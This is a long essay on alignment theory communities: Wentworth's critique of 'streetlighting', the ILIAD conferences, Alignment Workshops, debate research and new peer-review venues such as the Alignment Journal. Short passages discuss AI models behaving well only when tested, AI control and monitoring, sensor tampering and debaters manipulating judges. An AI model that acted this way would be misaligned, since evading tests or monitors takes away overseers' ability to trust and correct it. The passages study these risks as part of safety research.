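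Part of his explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, realises she has got nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and has some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see Bob's results, but measuring whether his work makes human survival more likely is very hard.

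This is plausible, and the effect could be strong. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one, and each year 80% of those on the hard problem give up, compared with 20% of those on the easy one. After two years, 2 people remain on the hard problem and 32 on the easy one. Wentworth grants that this result doesn't depend on which problem is important, so selection can explain why a field neglects a problem without showing whether the neglect is a mistake.

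Wentworth also thinks newcomers turn away from hard problems by reflex. Carol, another invented researcher, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and wonders whether they could do without reliable sensors. She sees nowhere to start, goes back to an easier problem within seconds, and finds a justification afterwards. His only outside evidence is a workshop on the puzzle game Baba Is You, where players who had to solve levels in one attempt apparently made the same kind of excuse.

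Commenters compared Carol with real researchers, though only from their own impressions. One doubted that researchers behave like her, since the field rewards people who point out new difficulties. Another replied that five years earlier people had openly said the real problems were too difficult, and that they needed to eat and have friends. A third, who had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety, thought the vast majority had chosen comfortable problems.

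Wentworth's remedy depends on finding people who don't turn away. In his experience these are mostly physicists, and he thinks they need roughly the skill of a physics postdoc. He explained in the comments that such people know a lot of applied mathematics, so they can often spot an analogy with something they have studied and borrow a method from it. He has only an undergraduate degree himself, and says the skill matters rather than the degree. Most people at ILIAD seemed to him to have that skill, though he gives no examples of the progress he saw there. One reader asked whether he had checked that physics postdocs actually do better, and whether anything had come of the conference.

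Finally, Wentworth wants physicists who join the field to have a separate community where others reward progress on the hard problems, and he thinks dedicated venues would help it grow. He spends only two short paragraphs on this, but it follows from the selection argument. If such a community cut the yearly dropout rate on the hard problem from 80% to 50%, 12 or 13 people would remain after two years instead of 2.

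Meeting apart would also keep people working on a hard problem even when it is hopeless or irrelevant. One critic guessed that such persistence had done alignment research as much harm as streetlighting (choosing problems because they are easy), and pointed to all the research agendas of 2018 that had made little progress since.

### Replies from other theorists

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was flattered by the praise for ILIAD but unhappy to see it pulled into an "alignment culture war". In one reply he parodied Wentworth as a physicist who has to keep reminding himself that only physicists do real work. In another he listed mainstream research he valued, including sparse autoencoders (a tool for finding the concepts a network uses), debate, and demonstrations of alarming AI behaviour. He thought the demonstrations probably influenced policy far more than long theoretical essays. He still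 believed theory was neglected and might be crucial, but he could easily imagine it arriving too late, or failing while ordinary methods succeeded. He also worried that insulting mainstream researchers would make theory harder to advocate.

Eight months later, the second ILIAD included debate among its topics. Wentworth had used debate as his example of an easy problem that attracts people for the wrong reasons, so the conference he had cited as a model was less separate from mainstream AI safety research than he wanted.

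Adam Shai, who works on computational mechanics, argued that theorists who think the mainstream approach is wrong should show it or do better. Turning an idea into an experiment or a concrete model helps convince other people and is also one of the main ways to find out that a beautiful idea is wrong. He warned theorists, himself included, against settling into the role of the outsider who says interesting things but never makes progress.

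Vanessa Kosoy agreed with more of the post than either of them. She wanted theorists to have their own organisations, conferences and training, and perhaps journals. But she had seen isolation go wrong at MIRI. In her view, MIRI made important progress but was something of an echo chamber, and out of hubris it paid too little attention to earlier research. She had not felt comfortable saying so while MIRI was paying her. She counted experiments as work away from the streetlight if researchers designed them to test or inform a theory. She also saw no need for everyone to be a physicist, since her programme had plenty of room for strong mathematicians.

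Kosoy thought theory was still neglected partly because MIRI had more or less declared defeat, which led many people to conclude that any similar approach was doomed too. She accepted that mainstream work was valuable, but thought one more researcher would now add much more to theory than to the mainstream.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people do mainstream work and 50 do theory, and that each doubling of either group adds a fixed amount of progress. One newcomer enlarges the theory group by 2% but the mainstream group by only 0.1%, so they would contribute as much in mainstream work only if doubling it were worth 20 times as much as doubling theory. This is a reason to have more theorists, wherever they meet. She argues for separate meetings because she worries that a small group will lose its standards if a much larger one dilutes it.

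The AI researcher Leo Gao had some sympathy with Wentworth's complaint, but compared it to the old objection that neural networks only imitate understanding. He said people who held that view kept missing real progress because it didn't look the way they expected. Wentworth answered that every field has plenty of bad work, but he was concerned that in alignment the bad work was the most popular. Gao replied that popularity had been a poor guide in AI too, and that the paper on scaling laws went almost unnoticed when it appeared.

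The two agreed that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, might be on track, although Wentworth thought it would need about ten times as much time as the field seemed to have. Most interpretability research is experimental, so Wentworth's main criterion is whether a result will still apply to much more capable systems, rather than whether it is theoretical. Some experimenters' work meets that criterion, which makes a meeting for theorists alone harder to justify by his standards.

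### Where newcomers come from

Wentworth blames the field's condition mainly on recruitment through effective altruism clubs at universities, whose members he describes as fairly standard science and engineering students. But a commenter with figures from the MATS mentoring programme reported that only about 20% of participants in its last four or so rounds had been undergraduates. About half of the people it accepts are working professionals. In the latest round, student groups came sixth among the main sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, online courses, LessWrong and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

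When LessWrong readers reviewed the posts of 2024, one gave Wentworth's post −4, partly because he was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants. The reviewer also thought that much of what he called streetlighting was a sensible preference for problems people can solve. Another reviewer gave the post +4 and found its accounts of recruitment and of researchers turning away from hard problems insightful, but thought researchers with good taste can also do great work by following their curiosity.

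The MATS figures contradict Wentworth's account of where people come from, at least for that programme. They are weaker evidence against his claim about skill, because a working programmer may know no more applied mathematics than a good undergraduate.

One comment supports Wentworth's wish for more venues better than his invented characters do. It came from a physics PhD student, just the sort of recruit he wants, who feared that AI would kill everyone. The student wanted to find out whether they had anything to contribute, but had no ideas of their own yet. The only way in they knew of was MATS, which they expected would push them into streetlight research. Some readers recommended MATS anyway for the mentors and the arguments. Another thought it would use up the energy the student needed for the real problem, and advised them to study the existing field as if its members were aliens.

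### Meetings where theory is one topic among many

By contrast, FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit founded in 2022, hosts the Alignment Workshops, which bring together machine learning researchers from companies and universities, along with people from government.

| Alignment Workshop | Date | People |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 2023 | 80 |
| New Orleans | 2023 | 149 |
| Vienna | 2024 | 129 |
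| Singapore | 2025 | Over 150 |
| San Diego | 2025 | Over 300 |
| London | 2–3 March 2026 | Over 200 |
| Seoul | 6 July 2026 | Nearly 200 |

The figures for the last four come from *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), *London Alignment Workshop 2026* and *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). The seven workshops add up to about 1,200 attendances, roughly three times the total for the three ILIADs if the third reached its planned size. The Center for Human-Compatible AI invited about 250 people to its 2026 workshop, where theory was again one topic among many.

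These meetings are much shorter, though, so theorists have time to hear what others are doing but not to teach anyone a new branch of mathematics. London's two days come to a little over 400 person-days, compared with at least 600 for the first ILIAD. Seoul's single day comes to slightly under 200, not far above the 175 planned for 35 people at Carnegie Mellon.

Only three of the 34 talks in London clearly presented a mathematical framework. The others covered subjects such as European regulation, biological weapons and detecting scheming in AI models. According to *London Alignment Workshop* (2026), the event was off the record by default, which probably helps company employees speak freely.

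A debate theorist would have heard two results there that a theory of debate has to account for. Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute had found that debate can backfire when the debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases. Rory Greig of Google DeepMind showed that debate can also make it harder for a model to manipulate an AI judge during training. Someone who goes only to theory conferences might hear of these results late.

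In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute held a three-day, invitation-only conference in London alongside a £15 million research fund. Irving (2025) explained in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* that a central aim was to get more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and other areas of theory working on safety, including people who had never done so. The event fell between a separate meeting for theorists and a mainstream safety conference, because the organisers most wanted theorists to attend but the host was a government body that also tests AI models.

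Some theorists go to both kinds of meeting. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon spoke at the second ILIAD in August 2025 and at the UK conference that October. In the slides for the second talk, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) set out to find limits on alignment that hold even in the best case, and then practical strategies that avoid them. The work on limits would suit an audience of theorists, and the work on strategies would suit engineers.

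### Shah's advice to theorists

Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, discussed in his London keynote how theorists could be more useful to people who train models. He had already given a talk called "How to theorize so empiricists will listen" by 4 December 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He gave similar advice in the interview and in London, where he also asked for testable predictions.

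Shah wants theorists to ask first whether companies care about the problem. The answer can change within a year or two. Researchers used to trick AI models into breaking their rules and conclude that companies were bad at alignment. According to Shah, nobody at Google DeepMind had tried to prevent this, because the models were too weak for misuse to be a serious worry. Now that the models are stronger, his team would gladly use research on the subject.

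Shah then asks whether the work offers a solution or a way to measure something. He says research that only improves understanding is worth doing, but his team is unlikely to use it unless it concerns a core problem. A solution also has to be cheap to run, fast, and simple to install. He recommends trying hard to make the obvious method work before inventing a clever one, since academics often make a new method look good by comparing it with a badly tuned old one.

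The estimator of the learning coefficient has a chance of meeting these standards because it measures something about a real model, but FairBot has almost no chance. Vincent Conitzer's London talk was a good example of theory that might meet them. He proposed using the game theory of imperfect recall, in which a player cannot tell which of several situations it is in, to stop AI models from behaving well only during tests.

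Suppose a fraction t of the situations a model meets are tests, and it cannot tell which. It gains g by misbehaving in real use and loses c by misbehaving in a test. On average, misbehaving then brings it

(1 − t)g − tc

If one situation in ten is a test, a model gains by misbehaving only when g is more than a ninth of c. A model that can recognise the tests will behave well during them, and no penalty will deter it the rest of the time. It is difficult to build tests that a capable model can't recognise, but the calculation at least gives a company a target.

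The outside research that Shah found most useful was Redwood Research's work on how to use AI models safely even if they might be working against their users. Google DeepMind already planned to monitor its models. Redwood distinguished models that can be trusted to do the monitoring from models that can't, and provided a way to compare the safety and usefulness of different arrangements. This suggests that a company will adopt a new concept when it comes with a way to evaluate something.

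Shah limited his advice to people who want a company to use their work more or less immediately. But a theorist who followed it would choose Bob's problem over Alice's, which is the pressure Wentworth complained about. That pressure comes from the situation of Shah's team as much as from his taste. The team has plenty of ideas but has difficulty adding one to a model without breaking something else. A theorist whose work is ten years from any application can learn a lot at a mainstream workshop but shouldn't expect many people there to need that work.

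### Does experiment correct theory or divert it?

People who disagree about whether theorists should meet separately often also disagree about how experiments affect a theory. One critic of Wentworth called agent foundations a castle in the clouds and thought the field's biggest mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real models. Another quoted the AI researcher Conor Leahy, who thinks people reason very badly through long abstract arguments without regular contact with reality.

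A commenter on the other side argued that experiments on neural networks often produce the wrong kind of data. The charges in a computer's memory reflect everything its operating system does, but someone who wants to understand the system would do far better to read its code. Studying a mind through its individual connections might be a similar mistake. Someone replied that a clever AI system could exploit low-level details its makers had not understood, so they would need to study both the low and high levels.

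The history of debate is good evidence that experiments can correct a theory. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described how Beth Barnes tested debate at OpenAI by having people argue about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes found and fixed several flaws, then got stuck on one that let a dishonest debater win with an argument so complicated that neither side knew where the mistake was.

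This flaw defeats the procedure for checking a million-step calculation in 20 rounds. If the second system can only guess which half contains the error, it reaches the wrong step about once in a million attempts. If it picks the correct half 90% of the time, it finds the wrong step in only 12% of debates. Irving says the flaw is easy to describe in theory, but researchers found it by experiment and still have no good solution.

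But Barnes's debaters were people. Irving says current AI models can manage only a few exchanges before their arguments break down, whereas people can argue for hours. Experiments on these models therefore can't yet show how debate would work between much stronger systems, and he sees mathematics as one way to study that in advance. Shah agrees that the good behaviour of current models is weak evidence about superhuman ones, but he expects many of the underlying problems to appear early enough for researchers to work on them with ordinary methods. If he is right, theorists lose little by staying close to experiments.

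Both sides have used the steam engine as an example. A commenter on Wentworth's post quoted Yann LeCun, who pointed out in 2017 that engineers built steam engines before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics. Hoogland drew the opposite lesson in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), a talk at a FAR.AI event, saying that people needed a scientific understanding of the engines to prevent disasters. Both are right about the engines, but engineers could study an exploded boiler and build a safer one, while many alignment theorists fear a first AI accident that would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

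Organisers could collect better evidence than analogies by asking people at ILIAD and at the Alignment Workshops what they are working on, then asking two years later what they had dropped and why. They could count a theorist as corrected if they gave up a claim because an experiment contradicted it, and as diverted if they gave up a question because nobody would fund it. To test Wentworth's claim about physicists, someone could give the same hard problem to physics postdocs and MATS applicants, and have judges rate the answers without knowing who wrote them.

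Debate may provide a test that nobody has to organise. As AI models learn to argue for longer, researchers will be able to see whether dishonest debaters start winning with arguments too convoluted for anyone to check. If they do, the theorists will have been right to work on a problem that experiments on earlier models could not have revealed.

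## Whether theorists need their own peer review: the Proceedings of ILIAD and the Alignment Journal

For years, most alignment theorists posted their work on internet forums and relied on readers' comments to check it. ILIAD's organisers tried peer review with papers from the 2024 conference, and this led to the Alignment Journal, which began inviting papers in 2026.

### What each side says about the other

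According to Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, academics complain that alignment researchers ignore the strongest criticism and overrate themselves. Alignment researchers reply that academics prefer small, safe steps over hard problems, can't abandon approaches that have failed, and are reluctant to criticise misleading work in public.

Theorists also have a practical problem with the existing venues. In April 2026, Jess Riedel and the others who planned the Alignment Journal argued that reviewers at machine learning conferences are rushed and overvalue short-term performance gains, while traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in the alignment literature. Workshops are more welcoming, but a workshop paper does little for an academic career.

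### The case for forums alone

Oliver Habryka and colleagues launched the AI Alignment Forum in October 2018 to replace an older site for agent foundations, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. In the launch statement quoted there, they wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested heavily in a conference or a journal. They chose a forum because they expected it to provide much faster and more comprehensive peer review.

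Theorists had good reasons to post their work on forums rather than submit it to journals. A journal editor has to guess who would be interested in a paper, while interested readers on a forum find it themselves and can reply within hours. Jeremy Hahn's report from MIRI's December 2013 workshop drew a serious criticism almost at once, and Hahn answered it with a better example. Authors can also correct a post whenever they like. Many of these researchers believe powerful AI may arrive within a few years, in which case a result would lose much of its usefulness during a year in review.

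The case for peer review rests mostly on papers that nobody comments on. As a hypothetical example, if each reader of a post had a 5% chance of noticing a certain mistake, 100 readers would almost certainly find it, but five would find it only 23% of the time. Two reviewers who each had a 50% chance of noticing it would find it 75% of the time, however obscure the paper. A forum would do better than the reviewers once a post had about 28 attentive readers, but long mathematical papers often have fewer.

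Peer review is also useful to people outside the field, such as deans and funders, who can't easily judge a forum thread and may want to know that someone qualified has read the proofs.

### The first issue

Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel released nine workshop papers in April 2025, eight months after the first ILIAD opened. They had been unsure whether enough people would submit, but enough did, and they thought the overall quality was good. They called the delay "silly" and said it should be two months at most.

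The organisers had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random. This guaranteed a supply of reviewers, but many had to review work outside their expertise. If the papers had been spread evenly over five subjects, nearly two-thirds would have had no reviewer from their own subject. The organisers also lacked experience, found it hard to apply a consistent standard, and had other work they considered more important.

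One paper written for this issue was about natural latents, summaries of data that John Wentworth hopes will let people and AI systems translate between their concepts. About a year later, its authors called it "mediocre" and replaced it with *Natural Latents*, a thorough rewrite.

The main fault was the choice of definition. For a deterministic natural latent, the summary can be calculated from either of two sets of data alone. For a stochastic one, the summary can be partly random, and each set only has to give the same odds for it as both sets together. The authors had used the stochastic kind because it covers more cases, but they then had to attach a confusing caveat to everything in the paper. They already knew that the deterministic kind gave cleaner results, so they did not need a reviewer to discover this fault.

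The theorem in the rewrite asks for less than the argument about Alice and Bob's coin, where both summaries had to meet both conditions. Call the two sets of data A and B. If A and B tell you nothing about each other once you know S, and you can calculate T from either of them, then S determines T. The theorem also survives small errors. In bits,

H(T | S) ≤ I(A; B | S) + H(T | A) + H(T | B)

where H(T | S) is your remaining uncertainty about T once you know S, and I(A; B | S) is how much A and B still reveal about each other once you know S. One can derive the bound as follows:

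1. If you know S and then look at A, your remaining uncertainty about T is at most H(T | A).
2. Looking at A also removed some uncertainty about T. The amount is no more than what A reveals about B and T together.
3. A reveals I(A; B | S) about B. Once you know B as well, there is at most H(T | B) left for A to reveal about T.
4. Adding these three amounts gives the bound.

If the errors are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02 bits, someone who knows S has at most 0.05 bits of uncertainty about T, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

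The rewrite appeared on LessWrong, where readers gave it the kind of review that forum supporters have in mind. One reader asked whether a single set of data would be enough, and learned that the proof needs at least two. Another noticed that the diagram for a second theorem left out a condition included in the text. Without that condition, Alice's "summary" could be a constant, which any summary of Bob's would trivially determine. An author first thought the reader had misread the diagram, but other readers joined in and drew a corrected one.

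The post had also announced a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too, which would have let the authors use the cleaner definition without losing any cases. They later added that the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem was still open. It's unclear who found the flaw. The episode is a point in favour of forums, though Wentworth's theory has unusually many interested readers.

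### The second issue

For ODYSSEY, the second ILIAD, the organisers stopped assigning reviewers at random and offered to pay them. They planned for about 25 submissions. Authors could submit manuscripts in any format, even Microsoft Word, and the organisers would typeset only the ones they accepted. Anyone could read the submissions during review and send the editor an unsolicited review, which the organisers might also pay for.

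The organisers kept the discussion between authors and reviewers private because they thought people would be more honest that way. When the discussion is private, readers normally learn only that the paper was accepted, so the organisers asked one reviewer of each accepted paper to write a *reviewer abstract*, a summary for publication beside the authors' own. It was meant to be what the reviewer would have liked to read before starting the paper, including the paper's weaknesses and its relation to earlier work.

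Reviewers received $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 for a reviewer abstract. With 2.5 reviews per paper, the organisers put the average cost at about $850 per paper. For 25 papers, that comes to about $21,000, or roughly 6.5% of what Open Philanthropy granted for the conference.

The submissions are still on the peer-review site OpenReview, and the conference page that Longterm Wiki preserved links to them. It's unclear how many the organisers received or accepted. The organisers seem to have missed their two-month target for at least some papers. The deadline was 25 June and the conference opened on 25 August, but Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues report in *An Alignment Journal* that reviewers were still replying to authors after the conference. The first reports were prompt but the later replies were slow, which may be because payment depended on the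 reports or because of the conference deadline. By April 2026 the organisers had not paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme.

### Three papers and what their reviewers wrote

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) takes up a conjecture from the Alignment Research Center. The conjecture is roughly that if a program has a property that would be an enormous coincidence in a random program, the property has a short explanation. If this is true of neural networks, interpretability researchers have a definite target, a full explanation of a network that accounts for its surprising properties.

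The paper's property is that no input makes all of the network's outputs negative. A network with 20 input units, each either on or off, has about a million possible inputs. If it has 10 outputs, each equally likely to be positive or negative, each input has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making them all negative, so one would expect about 1,024 inputs to do so. If the results for different inputs are independent, the chance that none does is about e^(−1024), which is too small to attribute to luck.

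Dunbar and Aaronson conjecture that a fast checking algorithm exists that meets two conditions. Some short hint makes the algorithm accept each network that has the property, and no hint makes it accept 99% of random networks. The second condition rules out an algorithm that accepts everything. "Fast" and "short" mean that the running time and the hint's length grow no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. This excludes trying every combination of inputs, since each extra input doubles the work.

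All this depends on random networks giving nearly independent outputs for different inputs. Dunbar and Aaronson found that very wide networks do this exactly when their activation function, the operation each neuron applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero over a bell curve. The common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, averages about 0.4. Every input shares that constant, which makes the network's responses to different inputs more alike. Two uncorrelated signals have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, after one ReLU layer and about 0.49 after two.

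A function that averages zero doesn't have this effect, and if it is nonlinear, it also weakens existing correlations. For example, the function x² − 1 turns a correlation of 0.5 into 0.25 and then into 0.06. A linear function would leave the correlation at 0.5. ReLU minus its average is also a nonlinear function that averages zero.

An anonymous reviewer described this as "a fairly straightforward extension of known results" but a useful one. Authors are usually less candid about their own work, and a specialist in random networks can see from this description that the conjecture is the reason to read the paper. But the reviewer abstract omits a limitation that Dunbar and Aaronson admit in their conclusion, which is that a network may have to be exponentially wide to make its outputs as nearly independent as the conjecture might require. They take no position on whether the conjecture is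 true.

In his paper, Abram Demski asked whether an agent using updateless decision theory would choose to keep using it. Agents using many other decision theories would not keep theirs. For instance, an agent that would pay a blackmailer would prefer to be one that refuses, so it would rewrite itself beforehand if it could. Demski proved that in certain "fair" problems an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided it trusts itself to follow its own advice. A second theorem gives conditions under which that trust is justified.

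Much depends on the definition of "fair". Any theory will look bad in a problem that punishes agents for using it, just as someone can always write an opponent that punishes PrudentBot for being PrudentBot. In Demski's framework, a fair problem is roughly one that responds only to what an agent decides, and the agent must also be able to send certain messages to itself. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, thought this definition might be the more important contribution. He warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic". He added that the framework suits updateless theories better than their rivals, which limits its use for choosing between them.

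Herrmann was hardly an outsider, since he had led the agent foundations track at the first ILIAD, but his warning was more useful than most outsiders could have written. His abstract is the best argument for the format, because Demski's paper is dense and a forum reader who gave up after three pages would probably not have left a comment.

In the third paper, Aryeh Brill modelled an AI system that divides a fixed capacity between circuits for single tasks and general circuits, which use more capacity but help with every task. Below a certain size, the system does best by devoting all its capacity to single-task circuits. Above that size, the best share for general circuits suddenly becomes large. The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, pointed out that nothing in the model learns, and that Brill doesn't explain why the jump happens. Saurous also found it unclear how far to believe that this is a good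 model of general intelligence.

Authors and reviewers had very little conflict over these texts, though the organisers had expected them to quarrel. Riedel and his colleagues chose the three examples to show the format at its best, so the others may be less informative. The format also preserves nothing about rejected papers, so if a reviewer finds that a promising idea fails, only the authors, the editor and the other reviewers learn why.

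### The Alignment Journal

Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, the managing editors, announced the Alignment Journal in early 2026. They chose a journal over a conference because they wanted to publish all year and to find reviewers in neighbouring fields, not only among people who had submitted papers.

Eight senior editors have the final say on scholarly questions. They include Vanessa Kosoy, Daniel Murfet, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Andrew Saxe of University College London and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford. Seven advisers help with strategy, among them Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving, Vincent Conitzer and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at OpenAI who won a Fields Medal in 2026. Some of these people have been part of the field since MIRI's workshops. Others made their reputations outside it, which should help reassure academics who suspect alignment researchers of judging their own work.

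The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the Journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund contributed more money, and NTT Research gave in-kind support. Principles of Intelligence, which runs the PIBBSS fellowship, is the parent organisation of both the Journal and Iliad. The editors expect to make the Journal independent later.

The table compares the three attempts at review. The Journal's figures are plans.

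| | First issue | ODYSSEY | Alignment Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Authors of other submissions, at random | Chosen by the editor, plus volunteers | Chosen by editors, who also consider volunteers |
| Pay for a review | None reported | $200 or $400 | About $500–2,000 |
| Reviewer abstract | No | Yes, $100 extra | Yes, about $300 extra |
| Time to publication | 8 months from the conference | Target of 2 months | About 1 month, eventually |
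| Authors may publish the paper elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Only as a preprint, or in an earlier, more limited form |

One possible pay scale would give a reviewer $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper that arrived a week early would earn $600. An excellent one that arrived two weeks early and led to the reviewer abstract would earn $1,500. Riedel and colleagues think an average of $3,000 a paper is reasonable, since research for a typical paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000.

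They also warn that editors might favour short papers to save money or overpay their friends, and that other academics might find the arrangement suspicious. Government employees and many foreign students can't accept the money. They can have it sent to a charity, though the editors admit that this is a weaker incentive.

Reviewers and authors may use AI systems freely. The editors are also considering giving reviewers a report from a specialised AI service. Each report costs $30 to $50 and takes about half an hour. If such services become reliable at finding mistakes in proofs, it will make less sense to pay people to do the same. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the definitions capture anything important, which is most of what Herrmann and Saurous wrote about.

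### What the Journal will and won't take

A submission should make a claim whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem, an impossibility proof, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong" can pass this test. The editors want more negative results, including failed attempts at a formal theory when the authors can explain the failure. A paper must also be correct, improve people's understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now.

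The FairBot theorem would pass the test easily. The estimator of the learning coefficient should pass too, because it applies to any network, but a report that one small language model learned in four or five stages might not pass by itself. The editors reject papers without review if they only describe what someone found inside a model, introduce a benchmark, or set out a research agenda with little technical content. But they also invite rigorous studies of misalignment in today's most capable models. A finding about how one such model deceives its users could be very important and still lose most of its significance if the developer deleted the model, so the editors will have to decide how strictly to apply the test.

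The Alignment Journal began inviting selected authors to submit in the second half of 2026, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It's unclear whether it has done so or has published its first paper.

### Archival and non-archival publication

The Proceedings are non-archival, so authors can publish the same paper in another journal or conference, before or afterwards. The organisers asked only that they mention earlier publication and don't submit to two places at once. This made the Proceedings an easy choice for authors, who got a review and, at ODYSSEY, a featured talk without losing the chance to publish elsewhere. The natural latents authors, for example, could still publish their improved version in another venue.

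The Journal is archival, so the article it publishes is the permanent version of record, and authors can't publish the same work in another journal or conference. They must post a preprint, so anyone can read the work without a subscription. They can submit a greatly extended version of an earlier workshop or conference paper, but just adding the proofs it left out isn't enough.

*An Alignment Journal* gives reasons for and against archival publication. Academics respect it more, and a single official version keeps citations together. But researchers may hesitate to commit their work to a new journal, which they would have to do to get its reviews. Young academics risk the most, since they may be applying for jobs with only one strong paper, and hiring committees won't have heard of the journal. Established professors risk much less, as do independent researchers who would otherwise have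 published only on a forum, so the Journal will probably have to rely on these two groups at first.

In their April 2025 plans, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel wanted a "living" journal, where authors could update a paper almost instantly and the reviewed version would stay available. The Journal now describes its published version as definitive and unchanging. Authors can still revise their preprints, but the editors have given up one of the forum's advantages to look more like an academic journal.

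### Readers' objections

When the organisers announced the second issue, a reader regretted that their website would have no public comments and asked for links to forum discussions. Riedel was open to this if authors could choose, but didn't want the editors to decide which online discussions deserved attention. Another reader asked about papers that fall between subjects, and about a catalogue of the different meanings of "agent". Riedel said the organisers considered whether a topic was worth studying and whether any other venue could review it substantially better. If none could, they preferred an imperfect review to no review, and the reviewer abstract could describe the reviewers' uncertainty. He said he would be glad to see the catalogue.

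A harder objection to the Journal's plans came from a reader who thought that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical, and asked whether the editors would take speculative philosophy that isn't yet clear even to its author. The editors replied that they could review a subject well only if they had a good editor for it, and that a new journal had to avoid seeming lax. They also said there was no point in a journal that excluded the work that matters, and suggested that someone compile examples of the philosophy it should publish. This doesn't really resolve the problem, because if the reader is right, reviewers can't yet say what would count as a mistake in the field's most important work, and that work will stay on the forums.

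Another reader worried about a flood of worthless AI-written papers and proposed that authors pay a deposit, which they would lose if the editors rejected their paper as slop. An editor pointed to *Quantum*, a physics journal founded about ten years ago. It charges around $700 for publication but waives the fee for almost anyone who asks, and its editors seem to have kept bad papers away from reviewers just by rejecting them. That is encouraging, but physicists have had decades to agree on what a competent paper looks like.

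Someone also asked what would happen if AI companies offered money, hoping to make their own kind of research more prestigious. The editors thought the bias, and the appearance of bias, would outweigh the benefit of company money. They were more open to personal donations from company employees, many of whom they expected to become donors in the coming years. Irving was an adviser from the start, and he and others have since moved between government, nonprofits and companies, so the editors will need conflict-of-interest rules whoever funds the journal. In April 2026 they listed those rules among the policies they still had to write.

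## Whether the meetings produced collaborations and results

The Alignment Journal would probably not exist without ILIAD. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel believed that game theory and cybernetics had each benefited from an early conference followed by a journal. They decided to do the same and tried a small Proceedings at the first ILIAD before committing to anything larger. Few other products of the theorists' meetings have such a clear history. Hardly any published paper names ILIAD or a Carnegie Mellon conference as its origin, and the most promising cases look weaker once one checks the dates.

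### What would count as evidence

A meeting can lead to theorems, papers, recruits or organisations, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

| Outcome | Evidence that would count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A result proved at the meeting | A report from that week, with the names of the people who worked on it | Someone had proved it earlier and only presented it there |
| A paper begun there | An acknowledgement, or an author's account of the conversation that started it | The authors already worked together |
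| A person recruited | A change of job or subject soon afterwards, and the person's own explanation | Organisers invite people who are about to join anyway |
| An organisation founded | Founders who met there, or plans they made there | The founders already meant to do it |

MIRI has the best evidence of results proved during a workshop. Five of the thirteen participants in its December 2013 workshop wrote the seven reports that MIRI released. There seems to be no comparable evidence for ILIAD or Carnegie Mellon. Even MIRI's evidence needs careful interpretation, because Vladimir Slepnev had proved the central fact of the FairBot paper before the workshop that produced the paper.

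### Conversations and papers

The best example of a paper begun at one of the recent meetings is the one Abram Demski wrote for ODYSSEY after talking with Scott Garrabrant at Carnegie Mellon in March 2025. Demski named the conversation, the place and the paper, though he and Garrabrant were old colleagues from MIRI. His discussions at Carnegie Mellon with Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, were more of a new connection, but no joint paper seems to have followed.

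ILIAD's deadlines may have contributed as much to papers as its conversations did. Demski spent part of a summer writing for ODYSSEY, and the first version of the natural latents paper was written for the 2024 conference. A deadline is useful to people who have unfinished ideas and no employer waiting for publications. Organisers could set one without the expense of bringing a hundred people to Berkeley.

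Two days after ODYSSEY closed, Wyeth and Daniel Chiang posted their first joint work, *Sleeping Experts in the Reflective Solomonoff Prior*, which at first looks like the kind of collaboration the organisers wanted. They studied Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that combines the forecasts of all computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. They asked whether it can make full use of forecasters that make predictions only at certain times.

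One can measure a forecaster's surprise in bits. If it gave probability p to what actually happened, its surprise is log₂(1/p), so a forecaster who treats every binary outcome as a coin toss suffers one bit each time. Chiang and Wyeth considered a "reflective" version of Solomonoff induction, whose programs can consult an idealised device that answers questions about programs like themselves. They proved that, up to a constant,

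total surprise ≤ each expert's surprise while awake + bits needed to describe the experts and their schedule

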